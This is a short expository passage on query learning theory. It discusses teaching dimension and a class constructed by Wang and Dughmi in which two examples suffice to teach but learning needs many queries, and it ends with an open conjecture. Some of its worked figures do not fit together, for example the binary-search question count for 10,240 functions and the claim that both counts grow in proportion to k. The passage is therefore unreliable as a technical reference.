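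Nobody has found a general way to tell which classes allow an exponential saving when the learner can build any question. The teaching dimension gave lower bounds for CP-nets, but a small teaching dimension does not guarantee such a saving. Wang and Dughmi constructed a class in which two examples are always enough to teach, but learning takes on the order of 1/ε questions.

Each function in the class has a number n, a baseline that rises slightly with n, and a bump in one of k positions. The bump moves to the next position each time n increases by one. A teacher who knows n can identify the function with two examples, one just above the baseline and one just below. For k = 10, the class has 10,240 functions, and a learner can find n by binary search in about 14 questions or try the bump positions one at a time in up to nine. Both question counts grow in proportion to k, and combining the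 two approaches doesn't change that. On a test that weights the k positions equally, missing the bump causes an error of at least 1/k.

Wang and Dughmi conjecture that an exponential saving requires the learner to be able to halve the remaining possibilities, at any stage, with a constant number of questions fixed in advance. They proved that this ability is sufficient. Their proof that it is necessary covers only the case where the total number of questions is within a constant of the counting bound, and the general conjecture was still open in September 2026.
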